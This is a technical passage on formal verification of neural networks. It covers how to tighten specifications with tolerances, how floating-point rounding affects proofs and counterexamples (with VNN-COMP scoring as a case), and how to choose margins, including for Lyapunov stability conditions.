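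The annual verification competition has become stricter about such cases. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results, one counting only exact violations and one allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. They included the second because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that a counterexample now counts as correct only if it meets the query's constraints with no tolerance. The organisers do not penalise a borderline counterexample, but they no longer use it as evidence against a tool that answered "unsat".

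### Specifications with "and" and "or"

Many specifications combine several inequalities. In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao and colleagues define strengthening for formulas without negation, in which every inequality has the form t > 0 or t ≥ 0. They replace each zero with δ and leave the variables' ranges unchanged. To remove a negation, they move it inward, which swaps "and" with "or" and turns "not t ≥ 0" into −t > 0.

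The acceptance rule carries over directly, because the combined margin is a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or". If g₁ and g₂ are the margins of two inequalities, then

min(g₁ − τ, g₂ − τ) = min(g₁, g₂) − τ,

and the same holds for max. Tightening every inequality by τ therefore lowers the combined margin by exactly τ.

To make the specification stricter, the lower limit must rise by τ and the upper limit must fall by τ. Suppose the two-neuron network's output y must stay between 0 and 0.61. With b = 0.31, the output ranges from 0.0097 to 0.6103, so the network breaks the upper limit by 0.0003. For τ = 0.001, the stricter specification is 0.001 ≤ y ≤ 0.609. The verifier rejects the network after one halving, at x = 0.5, where the output is 0.6095, above the new upper limit.

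A user who adds 0.001 to both limits would check 0.001 ≤ y ≤ 0.611 instead. This tightens the lower limit but loosens the upper one. No input breaks the mistaken specification, so the test accepts an unsafe network, no matter how small ε is.

"If" conditions make this mistake easier. The rule "if an obstacle is closer than 10 metres, the braking command must be at least 0.5" is equivalent to "the distance is at least 10, or the command is at least 0.5". With τ = 0.001, the strengthened version is "the distance is at least 10.001, or the command is at least 0.501", so the braking requirement also applies to slightly more distant obstacles. Changing 10 to 9.999 would leave distances between 9.999 and 10 unchecked, so a network that did not brake there at all could pass, even though the change may look stricter. When the condition concerns only the network's input, the user can avoid the issue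 by limiting the input region to distances of at most 10 metres. The tolerance does not affect the region, so only the braking command needs tightening.

An example from Kong and colleagues shows that such a condition is easy to overlook. They search for a Lyapunov function for a pendulum. This is a function of the pendulum's state that is positive away from the resting position and decreases over time, which shows that the pendulum settles. Their formula requires a scaled version of the function to be above 0.5 and an expression for its rate of change to be below −0.5. With δ = 0.05, δ-sat still guarantees that the first is at least 0.45 and the second at most −0.45, so these two conditions have enough slack.

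The formula also drops both requirements when r² ≤ 0.01 or r² ≥ 1, where r is the distance from the resting position, and therefore applies them only on a ring. Loosening these inequalities by δ drops the requirements when r² ≤ 0.06 or r² ≥ 0.95, so δ-sat guarantees them only on a narrower ring.

Tightening the inner limit by 0.05 would turn it into r² ≤ −0.04, which no state satisfies. The formula would then require the function to be positive at the resting position, where it is zero. One solution is to use a smaller δ. Another is to multiply the inequality by 100 before tightening it, which gives 100r² ≤ 0.95. Loosening that by δ gives 100r² ≤ 1, the intended limit.

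Kong and colleagues' second example is a system whose stiffness varies with time. They again use δ = 0.05, but require only that the function be above zero and its rate of change below zero. A δ-sat result alone therefore does not prove that the function is positive or that it decreases.

A VNN-LIB query describes the violation of a requirement, so the user has to loosen the output constraints in the file to strengthen the requirement. This follows from Gao and colleagues' proof that negating a strengthened formula gives the loosened version of its negation. For a classifier, "class t scores at least f_c" becomes "class t scores at least f_c − τ". Tightening the query instead would check only m(x) ≥ −τ, and accepting undecided verdicts could then approve a network whose minimum m(x) is as low as −τ − ε.

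Negating "class c beats every other class" also produces a query with "or", since any one of the other classes may win. Troxell and colleagues found that one popular verifier had a bug in handling such queries that produced false "unsat" answers, which the developers have since fixed. Strengthening the specification would not have made those answers reliable, because they did not come from a bounded error in the margin.

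The user can avoid the "or" by running a separate query for each competing class and accepting the network only if every run leads to acceptance. A requirement that itself contains an "or" cannot in general be split this way, because some inputs may satisfy only one alternative and some only the other, and then neither holds on the whole region.

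## Rounding error in proofs and counterexamples

The verdicts so far assume exact arithmetic. A deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after almost every operation. Its margin therefore differs slightly from that of the real-number function the verifier analysed. As a result, a verifier that is sound for real numbers may not be sound for the deployed network.

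### One sum, three margins

Single-precision numbers use 32 bits, 23 of them for the digits, and double-precision numbers use 64 bits, 52 of them for the digits. Tsao and Talbot point out that most real numbers, even 0.1 and 0.2, have no exact representation in either format.

Suppose an output neuron adds three contributions, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the requirement is that the output be at most 0.6. On paper the margin is exactly zero and the requirement holds. In double precision the result depends on how the machine does the sum:

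| Calculation | Margin |
| --- | --- |
| Exact arithmetic on the decimals | 0 |
| Exact arithmetic on the stored numbers | −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, rounding after each addition | −1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), rounding after each addition | 0 |

The second margin is negative because the stored 0.1 is slightly too large and the stored 0.6 is slightly too small. In the third calculation, the first addition rounds up to 0.30000000000000004, and the error carries through to the result. In the fourth, 0.2 + 0.3 happens to give exactly 0.5.

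A network's weights don't determine the order in which terms are added. A graphics processor may split a long sum among many units and then combine the partial sums, while another chip adds the terms one after the other. Because rounding error depends on this order, the same weights can meet a requirement on one machine and violate it on another.

Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.0000001 apart near 1, but about 0.06 apart near one million. If a network computes a small margin as the difference of two very large values, the rounding error can be larger than the margin.

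### Errors in the verifier's own bounds

The verifier also rounds its calculations. If the exact lower bound for part of the region is −10⁻⁹ and rounding turns it into 10⁻⁹, the verifier stops checking that part and may return a false proof.

Outward rounding prevents this. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up as it computes them, so the exact value always stays between the two. In the example, 0.1 + 0.2 becomes an interval from the stored 0.3 to 0.30000000000000004. Adding 0.3 gives an output between the stored 0.6 and 0.6000000000000001, and the lower bound on the margin is L = −1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is below the exact margin of the stored numbers. Likewise for U, the verifier should report an input as a counterexample only if its margin is still negative after rounding up.

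Outward rounding makes bounds slightly looser, so it can turn a proof into an undecided verdict, but it cannot create a false proof. The verifier PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, is floating-point sound when run on a CPU, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Exact fractions would avoid rounding, but they are slow. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) starts from a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses them. The certifier must calculate how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector, which takes too long with fractions for large networks. Murray calculates this in double precision instead, tracks the rounding error, and proves that the result is never below the true value.

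A bound computed with outward rounding does not always hold for the deployed network. It does hold if the verifier carries out the same operations in the same order as the network, because each interval then also contains the network's rounded value. But a method such as CROWN works backwards from the margin and combines the coefficients of many layers, which no forward evaluation does, so its L is a valid bound only for the real-number function.

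### From the verified network to the deployed one

The remaining error is the difference between the verified function, which uses the weights exactly as stored, and the function that the deployed network computes. Let m(x) be the margin of the first and m̂(x) the margin of the second. The numerical error bound η is a proven number such that |m̂(x) − m(x)| ≤ η at every machine-representable input x in the region.

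If L ≥ η, then at every such input

m̂(x) ≥ m(x) − η ≥ L − η ≥ 0,

so the deployed network meets the requirement. (Where a tie counts as a violation, L has to be greater than η.) For a strengthened run, the acceptance theorem gives m* ≥ τ − ε for every accepted network. The deployed network is therefore safe if τ − ε ≥ η, or τ ≥ ε + η.

For counterexamples, the inequalities are reversed. If m(x) < −η, then m̂(x) ≤ m(x) + η < 0, so the violation will occur on every machine that η covers.

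| Result for the verified function | What follows for the deployed network |
| --- | --- |
| L ≥ η | The property holds |
| 0 ≤ L < η | The smallest margin is at least −η |
| Undecided | The smallest margin is between −ε − η and ε + η |
| An input with −η ≤ m(x) < 0 | It may or may not break the requirement at that input |
| An input with m(x) < −η | It breaks the requirement at that input |

A verifier often computes the margin of a counterexample in ordinary floating point, which gives m̂(x) on its own machine instead of m(x). Two machines that are each within η of m(x) can differ from each other by up to 2η. A margin computed on one machine must therefore be below −2η to guarantee that the violation also appears on the other.

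The two-tanh network from earlier, with margin b + tanh(2x) − tanh(x), is small enough to work out η by hand. Doubling x causes no rounding error. Assume that the machine's tanh function is off by at most one spacing between neighbouring numbers. The two additions contribute at most half a spacing each, at the size of their results. Half precision, a 16-bit format, has much wider spacings:

| Source of error | Single precision | Half precision |
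| --- | --- | --- |
| Two tanh values | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00098 |
| First addition | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00049 |
| Second addition | 0.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00024 |
| η | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0017 |

With b = 0.31, the interval search returned a proof, but the run established only that m* ≥ 0.000016. This is well above η for single precision, so the proof covers a single-precision deployment. It is far below η for half precision, so a user who deploys the network in that format needs more. With ε = 0.001, τ must be at least 0.0027. The true minimum is about 0.0097, so a strengthened run with τ = 0.003 is bound to accept the network. (The verifier should use the stored constant, which in half precision is about 0.31006.)

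With b = 0.3, the counterexample at x = −0.53125 had a margin of about −0.00028. In single precision, its magnitude is more than a thousand times η, so the violation will appear on any machine that meets the assumption about tanh. In half precision, rounding could hide it.

### A proven error bound over a whole region

Working out η for a large network needs a systematic method. Murray provides one for Lipschitz-based certification, a fast way to check that a classifier's answer cannot change within Euclidean distance r of an input x. The check uses a Lipschitz constant K, the limit on the margin's slope that DeepGO also uses, and certifies x if the margin at x exceeds K·r for every competing class.

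The calculation starts from the error of a single operation. Under the usual rounding rule, the relative error is at most u, which is 2⁻¹¹ in half precision, 2⁻²⁴ in single and 2⁻⁵³ in double. (Results extremely close to zero need a tiny absolute error term as well.) A neuron with n inputs adds n products. The error in this sum is at most about

γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

times the sum of the products' absolute values, and the bound holds for every order of addition. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten-digit image, γ is about 0.00005 in single precision and 0.47 in half precision.

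Murray then follows the error through the layers. If the deployed network's values differ from the exact ones by at most D before a layer, they differ by at most αD + β after it. Here α is slightly more than the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and β accounts for the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the values. D is zero at the input. At the last layer, a similar calculation gives a bound E on the error in the margin between two classes. It adds the rounding errors of the two class scores, because the machine rounds the scores separately and the errors need not cancel.

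All this is valid only if no number exceeds the largest value the format can hold. Murray checks each layer for overflow before applying the error model to it. Each check covers every input within distance r of x.

The deployed network itself has no useful constant K, since rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The proof therefore switches to the exact network and back. Let E_x be the bound on the margin error at x, and E_ball the bound for all inputs within distance r. For any such input x′,

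m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball ≥ m(x) − K·r − E_ball ≥ m̂(x) − E_x − K·r − E_ball.

If the last expression is positive for every competing class, the deployed network gives the same answer throughout the ball.

For a branch-and-bound verifier, only E_ball matters, because L is already a bound on the exact margin. The largest E_ball over the competing classes can be used as η. The verifier's region is usually a box, so the ball must contain that box. A box that allows each of 784 pixels to change by r fits in a ball of radius 28r.

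Murray's theorem assumes that the machine computes the activation function without rounding. This holds for ReLU but not for tanh or sigmoid, so the theorem as stated does not cover smooth networks. Extending it to tanh requires a proven bound v on the error of the particular tanh function that the deployed network calls. With that bound, the extension looks simple, because D grows by at most v√n at a layer with n values. Sigmoid also violates a second assumption, that the activation is zero at zero.

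### How much rounding matters in practice

A Lipschitz certifier is cautious, since K usually overstates how fast the margin changes. One might expect this caution to absorb the rounding error. Murray tested the idea on the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, with three single-precision image classifiers. The search started from test images, moved each one across the boundary between two classes, and then closed in on the boundary. It looked for pairs of inputs that the network classified differently although the certifier had ruled this out. Murray stopped after finding 30 pairs for each network. The distances at which the certificates failed follow the precision of the format:

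| Format | u | Distances at which certificates failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A guarantee over a distance of 10⁻⁶ is too weak to justify deploying a classifier. Murray searched for ordinary 8-bit images that would refute a test image's certificate at the distances people use for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, and found none. A false certificate at those distances requires rounding errors larger than both the slack in the certificate and the overstatement in K, and these errors are tiny in normally trained single-precision networks.

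The certifier never checks that rounding errors are tiny. Murray altered the weights of the three networks so that some intermediate values became very large but cancelled in exact arithmetic. For the digit classifier, this increased the rounding error by a factor of about a million but lowered test accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at distance 0.3, and 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two networks, the search refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) and 370 certificates (7.9%). These counts are lower bounds, since the search can miss counterexamples. A user who receives a network from someone else therefore cannot assume that η is small and has to compute it.

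A branch-and-bound verifier is less protected against rounding error, because its proof may leave almost no slack, as in the run with b = 0.31.

Murray's corrected check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input, and Murray used it to certify the whole test set of a task with 500,000 inputs. The correction only slightly reduced verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method also certifies, except on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. Part of the loss comes from adding up worst cases layer by layer. Before deployment, a developer can instead run the network at x in both single and double precision, measure the difference just before the last layer, and add the much smaller error bound for double precision. Such measurements recovered most of the loss on CIFAR-10.

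In half precision, the worst-case bounds grew too large for the method to certify anything useful. The proofs are machine-checked, but these results come from a separate Python implementation that nobody has formally verified.

Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, a part of the ERAN verifier that also accounts for floating-point error. In single precision, GPUPoly allowed so much for rounding that it produced almost no certificates on four of the five image networks, which shows that a proven η can be valid but too large to be useful.

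### Verifying the program itself

Another approach avoids η by using a software verifier to analyse the code that runs the network, including every rounding step, so that the verified function is the same as the deployed one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight such tools on 912 tasks. The most successful, CBMC, gave 375 correct verdicts and 69 wrong ones with CORE-MATH, a library of correctly rounded mathematical functions. With the same library, ESBMC gave no wrong verdicts but only 131 correct ones. It ran out of time on 570 tasks and out of memory on the other 211.

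The choice of library affected the results. With functions from MUSL, a standard C library, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell to 25 and its correct ones to 354. With neither library it gave 121 wrong verdicts. A smooth network calls math functions such as tanh at every neuron, so a guarantee about its code depends on the particular version of tanh it uses.

### Counterexamples that failed on another machine

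Rounding became a practical problem for the annual verification competition in 2025, when the organisers reran the tools' counterexamples. Wu (2025) told the participants on 19 November, in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that some inputs had violated the specification on one kind of hardware but not on another. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the organisers had not seen this in earlier competitions.

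This is why they scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with an allowance of 10⁻⁶. In the main track, the scores and the number of "unsat" answers that counted as correct were:

| Tool | Score, exact | Score, with allowance | Correct "unsat", exact | Correct "unsat", with allowance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 1493 | 1493 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 1382 | 1370 |
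| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 1074 | 1072 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 747 | 728 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 810 | 810 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1122 | 740 |

NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. NNV had no incorrect results under exact scoring but 19 with the allowance, because a counterexample from another tool that narrowly failed the exact check now counted as refuting NNV's "unsat" answer. For each of the 19, NNV lost the 10 points for a correct answer and received a 150-point penalty, before the organisers rescaled the scores for each benchmark. nnenum lost no points this way.

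The allowance did not give any tool more correct "sat" answers. It only changed 433 "unsat" answers from correct to incorrect, 382 of them from SobolBox. That tool samples and optimises the network's outputs without proving bounds on them, and its developer describes its "unsat" results as "high-confidence but unsound", so many of those 382 answers may have been mistakes that exact scoring missed. The other 51 came from tools that compute proven bounds (apart from rounding), and some of those answers may have been right. Neither scoring method shows which answers were mistakes and which were right.

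### Why two contradictory answers could both be correct

An allowance changes the query being answered. The two-tanh network with b = 0.3003 has a smallest margin of about 0.000017. The original query asks for an input with a negative margin, and none exists, so "unsat" is correct. If the organisers accept any input whose margin is below 0.0001, then x = −0.53125, with a margin of about 0.00002, satisfies the loosened query and "sat" is correct too. Both answers can also be correct in δ-complete solving, but this does no harm there because the user knows that δ-sat is a weaker claim. In a competition that treats "sat" as a refutation, the tool that correctly proved "unsat" loses 150 points.

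Loosening the limits on the input causes a similar problem because it enlarges the box being checked, and a network can be safe everywhere in the original box but unsafe just outside it.

For 2026 the organisers therefore separated the question of whether an answer earns points from the question of whether it refutes another tool. They ran each returned input in a fixed software environment on a CPU and sorted the results as follows:

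| Input | Output in the organisers' run | Points | Refutes "unsat"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meets the limits exactly | Breaks the requirement exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Meets the limits exactly | Within 10⁻⁴ of breaking it | 10 | No |
| Any other case | | −150 | No |

The middle class protects a tool that has found a real violation close to the boundary, where the organisers' software may round the other way.

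The published results count this middle class together with exact counterexamples, but they imply that it contained at least two answers. On a benchmark of 50 cases about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN returned 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples, so each must have returned at least one for a case that α,β-CROWN had proved safe. None of the three tools received a penalty. If such a counterexample had been exact, α,β-CROWN would have lost 150 points, and if it had been invalid, the tool that returned it would have lost the same. Under the stated rules, these counterexamples must therefore belong to the middle class, which means that contradictory answers can both earn full points.

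The organisers call the new rule a compromise. Using the same software for every check makes the result repeatable, but the organisers' own run also has rounding error, and a counterexample extremely close to the boundary could still change class on a different system.

The allowance is also fixed at 10⁻⁴ for every network, while η varies between networks. For the two-tanh network in single precision, the allowance is almost 500 times η. With b = 0.3003, the input x = −0.53125 would earn 10 points, although no single-precision machine covered by η would show a violation there. For a network with very large intermediate values, 10⁻⁴ could be much smaller than the rounding error.

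Kaulen and colleagues suggested after the 2025 competition that researchers look for counterexamples that hold on different hardware. The condition m(x) < −η describes such counterexamples. To use it, a verifier would continue its search past the first negative margin until it found an input with a margin below −η, and would evaluate that input with outward rounding. If the smallest margin on the region lies between −η and 0, no such input exists, and whether the deployed network breaks the requirement may depend on the machine.

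## Choosing the tolerance and the margin

Acceptance is safe for any values that satisfy the rule τ ≥ ε + η, but whether a tolerance of 0.001 is strict or lax depends on the scale of the margin, which is arbitrary for many networks.

### The same network at ten times the scale

Multiplying every weight and constant in a classifier's last layer by 10 also multiplies all the scores by 10. The highest score stays the highest, so the network classifies every input as before. The margin also grows tenfold, so a search with ε = 0.001 on the new network does the same work as one with ε = 0.0001 on the old network.

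The two-tanh network with b = 0.3010 shows the effect. With ε = τ = 0.001, the interval search gives:

| Output layer | m* | Verdict on m(x) ≥ 0 | Strengthened test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.00072 | undecided | reject |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.0072 | proof | accept |

Scaling cannot make an unsafe network pass, because it doesn't change the sign of m*. But a developer can get any network with m* > 0 past any fixed τ by scaling up its last layer, so passing with τ = 0.001 is no evidence of a comfortable margin unless something fixes the scale. (Scaling does not help against rounding, since η grows too.)

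Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system is stable, can be rescaled in the same way. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train networks to act as such functions and note that any positive multiple of a valid one is also valid. Scaling the function down lets a verifier with a fixed tolerance finish sooner, but they call this speedup "merely degraded relative precision".

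The problem doesn't arise when the output has physical units. In the lane-marker example, the margin is in metres, so multiplying the last layer by 10 would make the distance estimates wrong. If a controller outputs a force in newtons, an engineer can compare τ with the smallest force that has a meaningful effect on the machine.

Class scores have no units, so one option is to state ε and τ as fractions of the margin's range over the region. With b = 0.31, the two-tanh margin runs from 0.0097 to 0.6103, so ε = 0.001 is about 0.17% of the range, and this percentage stays the same if the scores are rescaled. However, the range depends on the region. It is only 0.016 between x = −0.6 and x = −0.4, so the same percentage there gives a tolerance about 37 times smaller. Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant avoids this if the same constant is used for every region, and it lets the margin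 be read as a distance between inputs.

### Converting a margin into an input distance

Suppose a verifier has proved m(x) ≥ τ for every x within distance r of a centre point, and that m changes by at most K per unit of distance on the larger ball of radius r + τ/K. Take any input x′ in the larger ball but outside the smaller one. The nearest point x of the smaller ball is at most τ/K away, so

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − K · (τ/K) ≥ τ − τ = 0.

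The property therefore holds out to radius r + τ/K. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both τ and K by 10, so this radius does not change. Murray analyses the special case r = 0, where the proved region is a single input.

With b = 0.31, a proof that m(x) ≥ 0.005 on the interval from −1 to 1 extends the guarantee as follows:

| Source of K | K | Extra distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of the layers' norms | 3.16 | 0.0016 |
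| Steepest slope anywhere | 1 | 0.005 |
| Steepest slope outside the interval | 0.28 | 0.018 |

The last row is valid because the argument uses only the slope between x and x′, but the gain is far too pessimistic. This network is safe for every real x, because its margin is lowest inside the interval and rises towards b on the far left.

In deep networks K is usually much looser. The product of norms assumes that each layer stretches its input by the largest possible factor and that every tanh is at its steepest. If the norms overstate the stretching by a factor of three in each of four layers, K is 81 times too large and the extra distance is 81 times too small. The type of distance also matters. For an image of 784 pixels, a K measured in Euclidean distance gives an extra allowance of only τ/(28K) per pixel, because the smallest ball containing a box has a radius 28 times the box's half-width.

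The conversion works in only one direction, so shrinking the region by 0.01/K may not remove a violation of size 0.01. For example, when b = 0.29, m* is −0.0103 and K is 1, but the violating inputs lie around x = −0.53. The interval has to shrink from radius 1 to about 0.42 to exclude them all.

### What a smaller ε costs

Wei and colleagues verify their Lyapunov functions with a branch-and-bound search that can stop once U − L is at most a tolerance ε. For a system with n state variables, they prove that the number of boxes grows in the worst case as (K/ε)ⁿ if the bounds use only the slope limit K. If the bounds also use the slope at each box's midpoint and a limit H on the second derivatives, it grows as (H/ε)^(n/2).

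| State variables | Growth for a tenfold smaller ε, slope limit only | With second derivatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 8 | 100,000,000 times | 10,000 times |

These figures assume that the search runs until the gap closes, which it does only when m* is close to zero. When a network has a large margin, a smaller ε does not lengthen the search. With b = 0.31, for example, the interval search finds its proof in the eighth round whether ε is 0.001 or 0.000001.

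The number of variables often affects the checking time more than the tolerance does. Wei and colleagues fixed the tolerance at 10⁻⁶ and used a graphics processor to check that the function decreases for their smallest networks. This took 0.7 seconds for a pendulum (two state variables), 13 seconds for a cart balancing a pole (four), about eight minutes for a two-dimensional drone (six) and 9.5 hours for a robot arm (eight). The systems differ in other ways too, so the number of variables does not explain the whole increase.

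### What a larger τ costs

A larger τ rejects more safe networks and makes the remaining ones harder to prove safe, because the slack is only m* − τ. With b = 0.31 and ε = 0.001, the search returns a proof after 8 rounds when τ = 0.001. When τ = 0.009, it ends undecided after 11 rounds, which still leads to acceptance. When τ = 0.01, it finds a counterexample and rejects the network.

Rasheed and Konečný (2022), in *Auto-active Verification of Floating-point Programs via Nonlinear Real Provers*, measured how strongly slack affects proving time. Their programs are numerical routines instead of neural networks, but the inequalities are of the same kind, and one of their provers is dReal. In one test, a program applies a simple approximation of sine twice, and the specification limits its distance from the exact sin(sin(x)). They loosened this limit step by step. (LPPaver is their own prototype,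 which also works numerically.)

| Permitted error | dReal | LPPaver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00051778 | 194 s | 8.2 s |
| 0.00052 | 0.12 s | 5.3 s |
| 0.001 | 0.02 s | 1.3 s |
| 0.01 | under 0.01 s | 0.3 s |

The first limit leaves almost no slack. Loosening it by 0.4% made dReal about 1,600 times faster but sped up LPPaver much less. In another sine routine, dReal's time fell from 69 seconds to 0.09 seconds as the permitted error rose from 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. MetiTarski, a prover that manipulates formulas symbolically, took about 0.15 seconds throughout, so how much a tight specification slows verification depends heavily on the method.

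The values of ε and τ have to be chosen together, because τ must be at least ε + η. In the lane-marker example, the estimate may be wrong by up to 250 millimetres. Ignoring rounding, ε = τ = 1 millimetre means that the test may reject estimators whose worst error is between 249 and 250 millimetres. Reducing both to 0.1 millimetres would recover 0.9 millimetres of the allowance but, with two inputs, would increase the worst-case number of boxes by a factor of 10 to 100. For most cars, a coarser tolerance is the better choice.

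### Adding slack to the object itself

A designer can sometimes change the object being verified so that its true margin exceeds the tolerance, as with the straight lines that bound an activation function. The tightest upper line usually touches the curve, so the smallest gap between them is zero. A δ-complete solver may then answer δ-sat for every δ, even though the bound is valid. Rasheed and Konečný call such conditions "touching" and report that interval-based solvers usually cannot prove them.

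Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, solve this by moving the line. Their tool finds bounding lines for any activation from its formula alone. For an upper bound, it works as follows:

1. Sample the activation at evenly spaced points and use linear programming to find a tight line above the samples.
2. Estimate, with a fast local search, how far the curve rises above the line between the samples.
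3. Raise the line by that amount, plus 10⁻⁶ for errors in the estimate and 2δ for the solver's tolerance.
4. Ask dReal to prove that the line is above the curve. If it fails, raise the line by another 10⁻⁶ and try again.

Errors in the local search don't affect soundness, because the tool uses a line only after dReal has proved it valid. A smaller δ permits a tighter line but makes the proof slower. Paulsen and Wang chose δ = 10⁻⁷, so the deliberate shift starts at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

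For a single neuron, this shift is negligible compared with the gap of 0.006 that eight tangents left between the lines on the earlier tanh interval. But later layers can amplify it. In the earlier example of four layers with weight totals of 10, where C = 2,222, a shift of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ at every neuron could loosen the final bound by up to 0.0027.

Paulsen and Wang's experiments suggest that the slack did little harm compared with the benefit of bounding each activation as a whole. On a digit classifier with GELU activations, they certified 72% of the correctly classified test inputs, compared with 1% for a tool that broke GELU into simpler operations. The running time rose from 359 to 814 seconds.

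Loosening a specification matters more when other components rely on it. Rounding to the nearest integer moves a number by at most 0.5, but Rasheed and Konečný specified 0.500000001 to avoid a touching condition, which is a harmless change. In another routine, loosening the error limit from 0.00018 to 0.0002 would let MetiTarski prove the specification, but the limit for the sine function that calls this routine would then have to rise from 0.00019 to 0.00021.

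Training can also create slack. Wei and colleagues penalise a network at every sampled state where it does not meet a Lyapunov condition by at least a small positive margin. They start with a larger margin and reduce it gradually. Meeting the conditions at the samples does not prove that they hold at the states in between, but a network that meets them by a margin is more likely to pass verification.

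### Conditions that vanish at an equilibrium

Training cannot create slack everywhere in a Lyapunov condition. The system does not move at its resting state, so the Lyapunov function V does not decrease there. If the margin is the rate at which V decreases, then m* = 0 on every region that contains the resting state and meets the condition everywhere else.

For example, suppose a state x changes at the rate −x, and let V = x². V changes at the rate −2x², so the margin is 2x². The system is stable, but it fails to meet a required margin of 0.001 whenever |x| is below 0.022.

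The common remedy is to leave out a small neighbourhood of the resting state. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues checks the decrease only where V lies between two positive levels. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a verifier for ReLU networks, omits a small box around the resting state. According to *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), one reason to treat this neighbourhood separately is that values there are so small that computational errors can produce the wrong sign.

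Leaving out a neighbourhood weakens the guarantee. The system provably ends up near the resting state and stays near it, but it need not settle there. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) argues that this is enough for most practical needs if the excluded set is small. Whether it is small depends on the application. For the pendulum, Wei and colleagues exclude a ball of radius 0.3, which includes tilts of up to 17 degrees. The system may leave this ball again, and the guarantee only keeps it within a larger set around the ball. In simulations the pendulum settled to within 0.05, much closer than the guarantee requires. (Their systems also face continuing disturbances, which can prevent exact settling anyway.)

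Outside the ball, Wei and colleagues require V to decrease at a rate of at least ω(x), a small multiple of the distance from the resting state. This ω(x) acts as a τ that varies with the state, and it has to exceed the tolerance. Their algorithm returns "success" when it finds L ≥ 0, but also when U − L falls to 10⁻⁶ with L still negative, which the three-verdict rule would call undecided. A success of this second kind proves a decrease only where ω(x) is above 10⁻⁶:

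| System | Radius of excluded ball | ω at the ball's edge | Distance where ω reaches 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.00005 |
| Cart and pole | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Drone | 0.12 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Robot arm | 0.24 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |

For the pendulum, it is enough for a run either to end with L ≥ 0 or to stop because of the tolerance. For the other three systems, a run that stopped because of the tolerance would leave the decrease unproved between the ball and the distance in the last column, a gap that a run ending with L ≥ 0 does not have. Multiplying ω by 10 would close the gap in all three cases, provided the trained networks still met the stricter condition.

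Another remedy is to compare the margin with a quantity that vanishes at the same rate. In *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, Liu (2026) considers networks that approximate the solution of an equation prescribing how fast V must decrease. Liu shows that a fixed limit on the network's error in this equation, however small, does not limit its error in V, because the system takes infinitely long to reach the resting state and small errors along the way can add up to an infinite total. Liu therefore limits the error in the equation to a fixed fraction of the prescribed rate.

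Both sides of that condition are zero at the resting state, so verifiers report apparent counterexamples arbitrarily close to it. Within a radius of 0.1 of the resting state, Liu instead checks the second derivatives of the error. If the error and its slope are zero at the resting state, a limit on the second derivatives keeps the error within a multiple of the squared distance from that state. The second derivatives can be strictly below their limit even at the resting state. A smaller radius makes the original condition harder to verify outside it, while a larger one makes the second-derivative check harder. For a pendulum and a network with 400 hidden neurons, α,β-CROWN proved in about two minutes that the error is at most 0.0033% of the prescribed rate.

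A later paper, *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026), changes both the network and the margin. It multiplies a function already certified near the resting state by a positive factor computed by a network. For any weights, the product is positive away from the resting state and behaves like the certified function close to it. The paper then divides the rate of decrease by V. In the example with V = x², this turns the margin 2x² into 2x²/x² = 2, which no longer vanishes. Systems that slow down more sharply near the resting state also require dividing by a power of the distance to it.

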